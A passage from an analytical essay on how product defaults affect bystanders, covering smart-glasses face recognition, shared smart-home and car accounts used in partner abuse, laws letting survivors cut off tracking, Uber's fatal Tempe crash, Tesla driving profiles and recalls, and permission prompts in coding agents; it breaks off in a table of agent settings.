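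The recording light protects passers-by only if they see it, know what it means and have time to object or move away. It is unclear how many people do. The protection also depends on the wearer's honesty. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, notes that some people physically disable the light to film secretly. This is deliberate misuse, so Meta's default is not the main cause of the harm, but bystanders who see that the light is off are falsely reassured that they are not being filmed.

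Wearers may not always know that they are recording either. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that one wearer has sued Meta in California, alleging that his glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said the words that activate them. If he is right, the people he was talking to lost their privacy to recordings that nobody wanted.

Face recognition could let people who wear camera glasses identify others by looking at them. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put code for an unreleased feature called NameTag into the phone app that works with its glasses. According to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), more than 50 million phones had the app. NameTag would have turned the face of anyone in view into a set of numbers and compared it with profiles stored on the phone, without notifying the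 person. Bystanders could not have told from the recording light whether the glasses were filming them or looking up their name.

Meta had not switched the feature on. It told WIRED that the work was "purely exploratory" and that it had made no final decision, although Horne reports that the main components were in the app as early as January. Meta removed the code a day after the article appeared, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). The episode is therefore evidence of what the company was preparing, not of harm to anyone.

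Face recognition in Meta's glasses could greatly help a blind wearer who wants to know which friend has just walked in. Meta could limit it to people who have agreed to be recognised, much as some voice-cloning companies require a recorded statement from the speaker. Even then, the glasses would have to measure every face in view to find out who had agreed, so strangers could not refuse the measurement, though their names would stay private.

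## Home devices and cars controlled by one account

A stranger can walk away from someone wearing camera glasses, but people who share a home or a car with an account holder live with the device every day. They may use it and help pay for it without any say over what it records or who sees the recordings.

Thermostats, locks, cameras, speakers and car apps commonly have a *single-administrator design*. Whoever sets up the product creates the main account, which can be used to read the product's history, change its settings and add or remove other people. Everyone else gets a more limited account or none. Set-up is quick because the company deals with one person and never has to settle a dispute between two. The design works as long as everyone in the household wants the same thing.

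Even in happy households, people may be unable to change device settings that affect them. In *Disarmed Mode Detection Disabled* (2021), a post on the customer forum of Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and cameras, a husband wrote that he had turned off motion detection for when the family was at home. His wife's phone still alerted her whenever the dog went into the garden, and she could not change the setting. In an abusive relationship, the same arrangement lets one partner watch or harass the other.

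### Abuse through the ordinary interface

*A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), by Freed, Palmer and colleagues, is based on 11 focus groups in New York City with 39 women who had survived partner abuse, and on interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Many of the abusers these people described needed no technical skill. Freed and colleagues call such a person a *UI-bound adversary* (UI stands for user interface), someone who logs in normally and does harm with the same controls as any other customer.

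Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a family phone plan. The researchers heard 47 reports of abusers tracking victims with location services, such as apps for finding a lost phone, but only three of confirmed spyware, though 15 participants suspected it.

One woman's husband had given her a phone registered in his name. She asked the phone company to change this, and it refused because the account was his. Ordinary security measures such as stronger passwords don't help in her position, because they keep strangers out of an account and protect its rightful owner's access, and here that owner is the abuser.

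These counts show how many people raised each subject in open discussion, not how common each kind of abuse is. All the survivors had sought help at the city's support centres, and most had already left the relationship. The study is good evidence of how the abuse works but cannot show how many households it affects.

Removing someone from a smart home account does not always end their access. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020; IPV is intimate partner violence) cites a test of 19 popular devices in which 16 did not reliably shut out a person who had once had access, even after the owner changed the password or revoked that access. Most smart home devices also lack controls on the device itself, so a partner without the app may be unable to see or change what the device is doing.

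An abuser can also delete the device's history and then insist that nothing happened. The paper suggests keeping a history that neither partner can alter without the other knowing. This would barely inconvenience honest account holders, since few of them need to delete the history in secret.

### Christine Dowdall's Mercedes

In September 2022 Christine Dowdall, an estate agent in Louisiana, left her husband after a fight that turned violent. She drove her Mercedes to her daughter's house, five hours away. Hill (2023) reported in the New York Times that the word "mbrace" then began to appear on the car's display. Dowdall looked it up and found a location service connected to the Mercedes app, which she had used only to make loan payments. One night, when she was visiting a male friend, her husband sent the friend a thumbs-up.

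The car's loan and title were in the husband's name because he had the better credit score. Dowdall made the payments, had a restraining order against him, and had won sole use of the car during the divorce proceedings. She called Mercedes repeatedly to ask it to remove his access, but representatives told her that he was the customer and would keep it. One of them said this was not the first such call.

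The detective, Kelly Downey, said she had contacted Mercedes more than a dozen times without success and that the company had not responded to a search warrant. She eventually found evidence in the husband's internet records that he was using the app. Mercedes told the newspaper it did not comment on individual customers. Dowdall paid a mechanic $400 to disable the tracking, which also disabled the car's navigation and emergency call button.

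The app worked as its makers intended and was useful to the account holder. Dowdall drove the car and paid for it, but the account was not hers. A different design might not have stopped her husband from following her, since he could have hidden a separate tracker in the car. But she could have removed a hidden tracker once she found it, whereas she could not switch off the app's tracking even after she discovered it.

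A person's role on the account seems to matter more than the strength of their complaint. Reuters' *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* describes a woman in San Francisco whose husband had made himself the administrator of their Tesla account and listed her as an additional driver. She could not remove him without his password, and Tesla refused to do it for her, despite a restraining order, because he was still a co-owner of the car. Malwarebytes' *Why car location tracking needs an overhaul* (2024) describes a second woman who made similar allegations about her former husband but could cut off the car's internet access herself because she was the primary account owner.

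Carmakers could have let every driver hide the car's location. General Motors told Reuters that its OnStar system lets anyone driving the car do this, even if they are not the owner. With this option, the company does not have to decide which spouse is telling the truth in a dispute.

### Ring and the people at the door

Ring's recent AI features extend the account holder's reach to visitors and neighbours. The Familiar Faces feature recognises people who come to the door. When a camera gets a clear view of a new face, the software adds it to a library in the owner's app. If the owner names the face, the next alert reads "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". The library holds up to 50 people, and the owner can search past recordings for every video of a particular person.

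Ring's *Familiar Faces* lists the feature as off by default. However, the app offers to turn it on when someone installs a new camera, and a single switch then enables it on all the owner's current and future eligible cameras. EFF, an American digital rights group, asked Ring to promise to keep the feature off by default. Ring (2025) replied only that customers decide whether to turn it on.

Only the camera's owner opts in to Ring's Familiar Faces, although the feature would scan the faces of people who come to the door. EFF lists postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies among them. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone except the owner, Ring answered that it expected customers to follow the law and that a message in the app reminded them to do so. Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces* likewise describes prompts about getting visitors' explicit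 consent. Otter takes the same approach to consent in meetings.

A visitor who objects has to persuade the owner to delete the profile, and Ring adds the face again if the visitor comes back. Amazon's delivery drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), so a driver who wanted to stay out of these libraries would have to ask each householder. Ring deletes an unnamed face after 30 days if the camera has not seen it again, which helps a one-off canvasser but not the regular postman.

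Familiar Faces could also worsen the problem that Freed and colleagues describe. Only the account owner can manage the feature, while other household members just see the names in their alerts. A controlling partner who owns the account could label the other partner's friends and then call up every recording of their visits. This is an inference from how the feature works, not a reported case, but such abuse would take no more skill than the abuse in New York did.

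Search Party, another Ring feature, has the opposite default. Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works* describes it as enabled by default on every outdoor Ring camera. When someone reports a lost dog, the feature searches recordings from nearby outdoor cameras for a match, and during a wildfire it looks for smoke and flames. Consumer Reports adds that it scans footage without asking the owner each time, but that the owner decides whether to share anything it finds.

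| | Familiar Faces | Search Party |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | On |
| What it looks for | Faces | Lost dogs, smoke and flames |
| Who benefits most | The camera's owner | Neighbours |
| Who can turn it off | The account owner | The camera's owner |

The Search Party default helps outsiders in a way that an opt-in probably would not. The owner of a lost dog benefits from other people's cameras, and most of those people would never look for the setting. But the default also accustoms people to a network of private cameras that a company can search at once. Privacy groups fear that Ring will later use the network to look for people. Ring told EFF that it could not identify every camera that had seen a given person's face, so their fear concerns future use and is not evidence of harm so far.

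### How the two Ring features stand now

Public pressure has changed Ring's plans more than its defaults. A Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party drew widespread criticism in February 2026, and Ring then cancelled a planned partnership with the surveillance company Flock, according to Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*. Ring kept Search Party, and its *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* lists the feature as available on all its doorbells and outdoor cameras in the United States. Owners can turn it off for each camera.

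Fight for the Future, which campaigns against Ring, welcomed a new form of encryption that the company began to introduce in autumn 2026. Ring keeps the key to a customer's video for 24 hours, and after that only the customer has it. This should make it harder for Ring's employees or the police to get footage more than a day old from the company. It does not protect anyone from the customer, who is the person a survivor of partner abuse has to worry about.

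In June 2026 Hale reported, in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, on a proposed class action over Ring's Familiar Faces feature. By October there were at least three such suits over doorbell face recognition, one against Amazon and two against Google, which has a similar feature in its Nest cameras. According to SmarterArticles, the companies say in their defence that the data is protected and stays on the device. Ring's own help page states that the profiles are stored in the cloud, so the claim that the data stays on the device cannot be right for Ring.

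Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Quebec or the city of Portland, Oregon, and cites local legislation as the reason. These exclusions suggest that such laws protect visitors better than anything in the app. Where the law requires a company to get consent from the people whose faces it measures, Ring has chosen not to offer the feature rather than ask visitors for consent. That protects delivery drivers, but it also deprives some residents, such as those with poor eyesight, of a useful way to tell who is outside.

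### Two laws that take away the account holder's veto

American legislators have tried changing who can end shared access to phones and cars. The federal Safe Connections Act of 2022 requires phone companies to separate a survivor's line from a plan shared with an abuser. California's *Senate Bill No. 1394* (2024) does something similar for cars and also requires a switch inside the vehicle.

| | Safe Connections Act | SB 1394: request to the carmaker | SB 1394: switch in the car |
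|---|---|---|---|
| What it ends | The shared phone contract | Another person's remote access to the car | Other people's view of the car's location |
| Proof | A document recording the abuse | The vehicle's identification number and proof of legal possession | None, or the mobile number on the account |
| Deadline | Two business days | Two business days | Immediate |
| In force | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 for existing cars that can get the software, 2028 for new ones |

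None of these procedures requires the account holder's approval, and neither law lets the company charge for carrying out the request.

Under the phone law, the survivor can submit a police report, a restraining order or a signed statement from a professional such as a doctor or social worker. She does not need a criminal conviction. She may ask the company to remove either her own line or the abuser's, and she can include the lines of children in her care. The company must keep the request confidential and destroy her documents within 90 days.

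To use the Californian procedure, a driver has to show either a title to the car or a court order giving her possession or exclusive use of it. She does not have to prove abuse. Such an order takes priority over a title in both names. Carmakers have to put a prominent link labelled "How to disconnect remote vehicle access" on their websites.

If Dowdall had lived in California after the law took effect, the court order that gave her sole use of the car should have been enough, even though her husband held the title. Mercedes could not have turned her away on the grounds that he was the customer. But she had no such order on the night she fled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) worried that even two business days was too long for somebody who needed the car to escape. A request that arrives on a Friday evening could take until Tuesday.

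The switch deals with this problem because a driver can use it without a password or an app, and only somebody inside the car can turn location access back on. The carmaker may not notify the account holder, although he can presumably see that the map has stopped updating. The switch does not cover remote commands, so he might still be able to sound the horn or run the heating until the company acts on a request.

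Phone companies do tell the account holder. AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) explains that he gets an alert when a line is separated but no warning beforehand. The law also requires the company to tell the survivor when it intends to notify him. Some abusers become more violent when they lose control, so a switch that is easy to use may not be safe to use. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) therefore suggests documenting the tracking first and talking to an advocate about a safety plan.

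### Whether survivors use them

The best figures on use are for a discount attached to the phone law, which gives survivors in financial difficulty up to six months of help with phone or internet costs through Lifeline, a federal programme for people on low incomes. *Evaluating The Effectiveness of Emergency Lifeline Support For Survivors Report* (2025), by the FCC, America's telecommunications regulator, counts 5,429 applications between September 2024 and December 2025. Of these, 2,469 qualified under Lifeline's ordinary rules. Only 17 of the remaining 2,960 qualified as survivors under the new rules, and two people enrolled.

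Most of the other applicants had failed to show that they had asked for a line separation. The FCC also blames low public awareness and notes that the ordinary discount lasts longer. Even so, the loss of more than 99% of 2,960 applicants shows how many people a request for paperwork can exclude. The requirement was meant to keep out people who did not qualify, and presumably some of the applicants did not. It probably also stopped survivors who had left home without their documents.

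These figures do not show how many survivors separated a phone line, since many of those who did may never have applied for the discount. The FCC asked organisations that work with survivors, among others, whether survivors could get a line separated without much difficulty. Sixteen respondents said yes, eight said no and 53 did not know. Only about 3.4% of the surveys got a response, so the results are little more than anecdotal.

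There seem to be no comparable figures for SB 1394, whose request procedure is less than 18 months old. The Markup's *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (2024) reports that the bill's sponsors told legislators carmakers routinely denied survivors' requests, which is evidence that the procedure is needed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the bill, which suggests that carmakers did not expect it to be ruinous.

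### Removal as a form of abuse

The San Francisco woman also sued Tesla for leaving her husband's access in place, and lost. Judge Curtis Karnow asked how the company was supposed to tell whether her allegations were true. "A jilted partner might fabricate misuse charges to punish the other," he wrote. Her husband denied misusing the app, and the app could not do some of what she described, such as start songs with disturbing lyrics while she drove. But a family court had found that he had repeatedly abused her physically, which he acknowledged.

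The FCC's *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2023) allows phone companies to check that a document is authentic but forbids them to assess whether its contents are true or to question a survivor about what happened to her. If a request turns out to be fraudulent, the phone law shields a company that reasonably relied on the documents. These rules protect survivors from sceptical call-centre workers, but they also mean that a police report based on a lie can be enough for a request to succeed.

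A different risk with the Californian request is that an abusive co-owner, whose title counts as proof, could use it to remove his partner from the app. She could answer with a court order if she had one, but otherwise whoever files first has an advantage.

How much certainty a company should demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let H be the harm to a genuine survivor if the company refuses, L the loss to an innocent account holder if it removes them wrongly, and p the share of requests that are genuine. Removing access does less harm on average when

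p × H > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (L + H)

If a wrongful refusal is nine times as harmful as a wrongful removal, the company should grant requests as long as more than one in ten is genuine. A ratio near that seems reasonable for car tracking, since an innocent person who loses access to the car's location still has the car and can go to court. Judge Karnow was right that Tesla could not know who was telling the truth, but Tesla could still have chosen the less dangerous mistake.

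The same rule would be reckless for a front-door lock. Someone wrongly removed from the account could be locked out of their home, perhaps by the abuser, so L may be as large as H, and the company would need to believe that at least half the requests were genuine. Easy removal would also attract more false requests, which lowers p. A physical key or a keypad code that nobody else can cancel remotely would be a better safeguard, because it protects one person's access without giving them control over anyone else's.

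The switch in the car has a similar advantage. It ends the tracking without changing either partner's account or ownership of the car, so a vindictive person gains little by pressing it. A thief might gain more, because the owner could no longer follow the stolen car on the map. SB 1394 lets carmakers ask for the mobile number on the account before the switch works, and a spouse usually knows that number while a thief is unlikely to. The law's definition of the switch doesn't cover the carmaker's own ability to locate the vehicle, so the carmaker could still help the police find a stolen car.

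## Driving software tuned for the person in the car

Remote access to a car lets an account holder track or harass the driver. Driving software can also harm people outside the car, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no account and may not know that a computer is driving. The people inside want a quick, smooth journey, and braking for every doubtful shape makes the ride unpleasant. But if the car delays braking, it may hit somebody.

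### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

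| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | The car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately "other" and vehicle (lidar) | No reaction |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, outside the car's path | No reaction |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
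| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The human operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing the road outside marked crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

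### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Engineers call this rate of change *jerk*, and passengers feel it as a jolt. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software didn't sound an alarm to prompt her.

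If the danger remained and the car could still avoid a collision within those two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If a collision was unavoidable, it only sounded the alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Passenger comfort can't have been the main motive by then, since Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017. A needless emergency stop can also cause a rear-end crash. But the same trade-off exists in cars that do carry passengers. Suppressing false alarms gives them a smoother ride, but the person in front of the car suffers most if the software fails to respond to a real hazard.

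The rule for granting survivors' requests to cut off a car's tracking also works for braking. The car should brake when p > L / (L + H), where p is the chance that the hazard is real, L is the harm done by a needless emergency stop, and H is the harm of failing to brake for a real person. If hitting someone is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake even when p is only about one in a thousand. Waiting a second gives the software a better estimate of p, but at 43 mph the car travels 19 metres in that time.

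The delay was probably not decisive by itself. A rough calculation from the speeds in the NTSB report suggests that a car that braked at once, but kept to Uber's limit on jerk, would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the car would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph, a speed that a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The slight extra time might even have let her get out of its way.

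Uber had also disabled a better safeguard. The car, a Volvo XC90, came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research in Britain tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

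Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and has since kept Volvo's system on during its tests, which shows that the technical conflict could be solved. If Uber had made these changes before the crash, the woman would probably have lived.

### The operator and the other causes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the delay, as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

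The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. The other contributing factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber had made the operator's job harder a few months earlier. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. With Volvo's automatic braking off and Uber's own software delaying its response, the company relied on that person to notice danger without help. When tests resumed in December 2018, each car carried two people again.

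### Whether cautious software is dangerous too

Carmakers can object that software which brakes too readily also endangers people. Uber's records give this some support. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. Unexpected stops could explain this pattern. But drivers also rear-end cars driven by humans, and the count does not show how many of the 25 crashes followed a needless stop.

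Owners of Tesla's 2021 and 2022 models complained that the cars suddenly slowed on clear roads, a problem that became known as *phantom braking*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, investigated 695,000 cars for more than four years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents, from complaints to the agency and Tesla's records. The agency identified no crashes and closed the case in June 2026, though it did not rule out a defect.

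These incidents were typically milder than an emergency stop. The cars lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, mostly at higher speeds, and drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator. Drivers behind them may have had frightening moments that nobody recorded. Even so, 25,900 incidents without a known crash are good evidence that this kind of needless braking is more often unpleasant than dangerous.

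Companies can also reduce false alarms without making the car slower to react. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and reports fell to 19 in 2025, although fading publicity may explain part of the drop. Uber says that removing its one-second delay did not increase false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

Drivers may switch off a system that annoys them, and pedestrians then lose its protection. Any warning that is usually wrong carries this risk, including an AI agent's permission prompts. But emergency braking can be fast and still acceptable to drivers. Volvo sold its system as standard equipment, and in the simulation it began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's software had not yet recognised an emergency by then.

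### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains legally responsible. Drivers can choose a profile that sets how assertively the car drives. The Assertive profile followed the car in front more closely and changed lanes more often, according to CarExpert. It also allowed what Tesla called a rolling stop.

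This function let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every road at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions:

- The driver had enabled the function in the profile settings.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient, and no road into the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph.

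Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to the recall by saying "there were no safety issues". He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports. The conditions did make the function safer than ignoring the sign, and many human drivers also roll through empty junctions. But the conditions protected a pedestrian only if the software detected and recognised her, which Uber's software had failed to do in Tempe. A full stop takes perhaps a second or two longer and gives the driver and the software more time to detect somebody they have missed.

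Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function in October 2020. NHTSA met with the company twice in January 2022, and Tesla decided to remove the function the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crash, injury or field report connected with rolling stops, so the recall addressed a risk and is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, though. The drivers had chosen the function and had no reason to complain when it worked as intended. A pedestrian who had to step back from the kerb would not have known which profile the car was using, or that the car had profiles. Phantom braking affected far more cars, but it also disturbed the people inside them, who reported it thousands of times.

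### Why the regulator could act quickly

Traffic law already required a complete stop, so NHTSA did not have to work out what a driver owes to other people at a junction. In the disputes over Grok and Otter, the companies could argue about what they owed to people who were not their customers, or whether the user alone was responsible, but Tesla could hardly argue that its customers' preferences changed the law on stop signs. The function could therefore count as a defect even though it worked as designed, and the recall report puts the share of affected cars with the defect at 100%.

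The remedy was also unusually easy to deliver. Tesla planned to start sending out the software update in early February, less than a month after its first meeting with NHTSA, and owners did not have to visit a garage. Drivers who installed the update could not keep the old setting, so pedestrians' safety no longer depended on what those drivers had selected.

Even with one setting removed, the software still broke some traffic rules. In February 2023, regulators pressed Tesla into recalling all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD (Fortune, 2023). The software could drive straight on from a turning lane, fail to stop completely, or break speed limits. Updates can also make cars drive more aggressively, just as quickly as they can make them safer.

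### "Mad Max"

In October 2025, a Tesla update added a speed profile called "Mad Max". It offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile, according to the release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* reports that Tesla first tried a profile with this name in 2018 and revived the name alongside a slower profile called "Sloth".

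A post promoting Tesla's new "Mad Max" mode recommended it to people who were "running late". *Feds probe Tesla about its “Mad Max” mode* reports a critic's reply that Tesla was "deliberately programming cars to exceed speed limits and drive aggressively". Videos on social media appeared to show cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs, but such clips can't show how often this happened.

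NHTSA asked Tesla for information within days. It also said that the "human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2025). X made a similar argument about Grok's users. The argument is stronger for cars, because the driver chooses the profile, can brake at any moment and may be hurt in a crash. But making the driver liable does little for a pedestrian who has already been hit, and Tesla still decides which profiles to offer.

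"Mad Max" is also harder to regulate than the rolling stop, which broke the law every time a car used it. A fast profile can stay within the speed limit in slow traffic, so a regulator would need to know how often it speeds and by how much. Tesla could reasonably argue that a car should keep pace with traffic, because one that keeps strictly to the limit on a busy motorway forces others to overtake it. That argument doesn't cover frequent lane changes to get past other cars.

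Drivers have to select "Mad Max", so it is not a default. A less publicised change may have affected more people. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025) reproduces an owner's complaint to NHTSA that the new software no longer let drivers in the Standard profile cap their speed at, for example, 10% above the limit. The owner said the car now often sped on highways. This is one person's account, and a driver could presumably switch to a slower profile. If the account is accurate, though, careful drivers lost a setting that had also protected people outside the car.

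### The investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million Teslas. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In most incidents, the car ran a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

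These incidents differ from the rolling stop because hardly any driver wants to run a red light into crossing traffic. They look like mistakes that endangered people both inside and outside the car, so they are weak evidence that Tesla favoured its customers over other people.

Tesla says FSD requires a fully attentive driver. NHTSA agrees that the driver is responsible, but it is investigating whether the software acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to intervene. The Tempe crash raised a similar problem, since the operator heard no alarm until a fifth of a second before impact.

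The investigation may not show whether the faster profiles are more dangerous. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a December letter to Tesla, NHTSA defines the suspected defect in terms of signals, signs, lanes and railway crossings. For each incident, the agency asks whether the owner had bought FSD, subscribed to it or received a free trial, but does not specifically ask which speed profile was on.

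In January 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to respond to its information request. Tesla had searched its files for words that might describe a violation and still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla said the search had returned many unrelated records, so this figure is not a count of violations. NHTSA gave it until 23 February. The investigation was still running in March, when Electrek reported that NHTSA had moved a separate inquiry into FSD's performance in poor visibility, covering nine incidents, one of them fatal, to a more advanced stage. The traffic-violation investigation does not seem to have produced an outcome since.

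These counts don't show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver. Owners supplied many of the complaints, and Tesla reports crashes to NHTSA under a federal order. A fair comparison would need the number of miles driven with FSD on, which was requested in the December letter, and figures for human drivers on similar roads.

The public records of later crashes have similar gaps. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirm its driver assistance was on. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot system was reportedly engaged, and noted that the federal records are redacted. A system can be on during a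 crash without having caused it, and none of these reports links a death to an assertive profile.

### Cars without a driver

Tesla now also runs driverless taxis, which have no driver to hold responsible. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether these cars break the speed limit in active school zones, and the agency began evaluating the request on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 of these cars and lists four reported incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The evidence is thin, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

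If the allegation is true, the case would resemble the rolling stop more than "Mad Max". Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) says the inquiry concerns posted limits near schools, and those limits exist to protect children outside the car. Tesla could presumably correct the whole fleet with one update. Driving half a mile at 20 mph instead of 30 would delay passengers by only 30 seconds.

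## Approval prompts in coding agents

A *coding agent* writes software and runs commands on its user's computer, often with full access to the user's files and company systems. One wrong command can delete or publish a company's records, which may harm customers who have never heard of the agent. The traditional safeguard is a *permission prompt*, a message asking the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Programmers can switch these prompts off if the agent asks too many questions.

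The best available evidence suggests that most people stop very few dangerous commands when they answer approval prompts, and that an automated check stops far more. Replacing the prompts with such a check may therefore protect other people better, as well as being more convenient for the account holder.

### The dispute over usable security

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that a system refuse access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. A design mistake in such a system will usually block something that should be allowed, and people will notice, whereas a mistake in a system that allows everything not explicitly forbidden can easily go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy to use, so that people would routinely apply it correctly. A coding agent that asks for approval before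 every action follows the first recommendation, but it fails the second if people approve without reading.

In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse found a similar conflict over passwords at work, using 139 questionnaires and interviews with 30 people. Employees who had to remember several passwords and change them often tended to write them down or choose ones that were easy to guess. Adams and Sasse blamed the rules, which weakened the passwords they were meant to strengthen, rather than the employees.

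Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ignoring security advice can be rational. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is 360 seconds per user per year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day takes more of users' time than the attack does, even if it prevents every attack. Users have even less reason to follow the advice when someone else bears the loss, such as a bank that refunds customers after fraud.

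Like the consent screens discussed earlier, a permission prompt protects outsiders only if the developer reads it. Reading every prompt takes the developer's time, but the company's customers may suffer much of the damage if a bad command gets through.

Studies of real warnings show that people ignore some much more than others. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 people and observed 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions* (2012). At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

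Some web browser warnings were more effective. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but they ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates and 33% of Firefox's. Herley had already pointed out that nearly all certificate warnings were false alarms, which gave people good reason to dismiss them.

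Design also affects whether users heed a warning. When Felt and colleagues later made the safe choice more prominent in Chrome's certificate warning, the share of users who took it rose by nearly 30 percentage points, although many still did not understand the danger (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). A warning can work if it is rare, usually right and well designed, but permission prompts in coding agents are frequent and mostly concern harmless commands.

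### The settings that agents offer

Coding agents offer five main ways to control what they do:

| Setting | Who or what decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The user, for every action | Constant interruptions |
| Remember the answer | The user, once for a session or permanently | One answer may cover far more than the user had in mind |
| Restricted workspace | Limits on the files and networks the agent can reach | It blocks some legitimate work and leaves the files inside exposed |
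| Automated check | A second AI model | The model makes mistakes |
| No check | Nobody | Nothing stops a harmful action |

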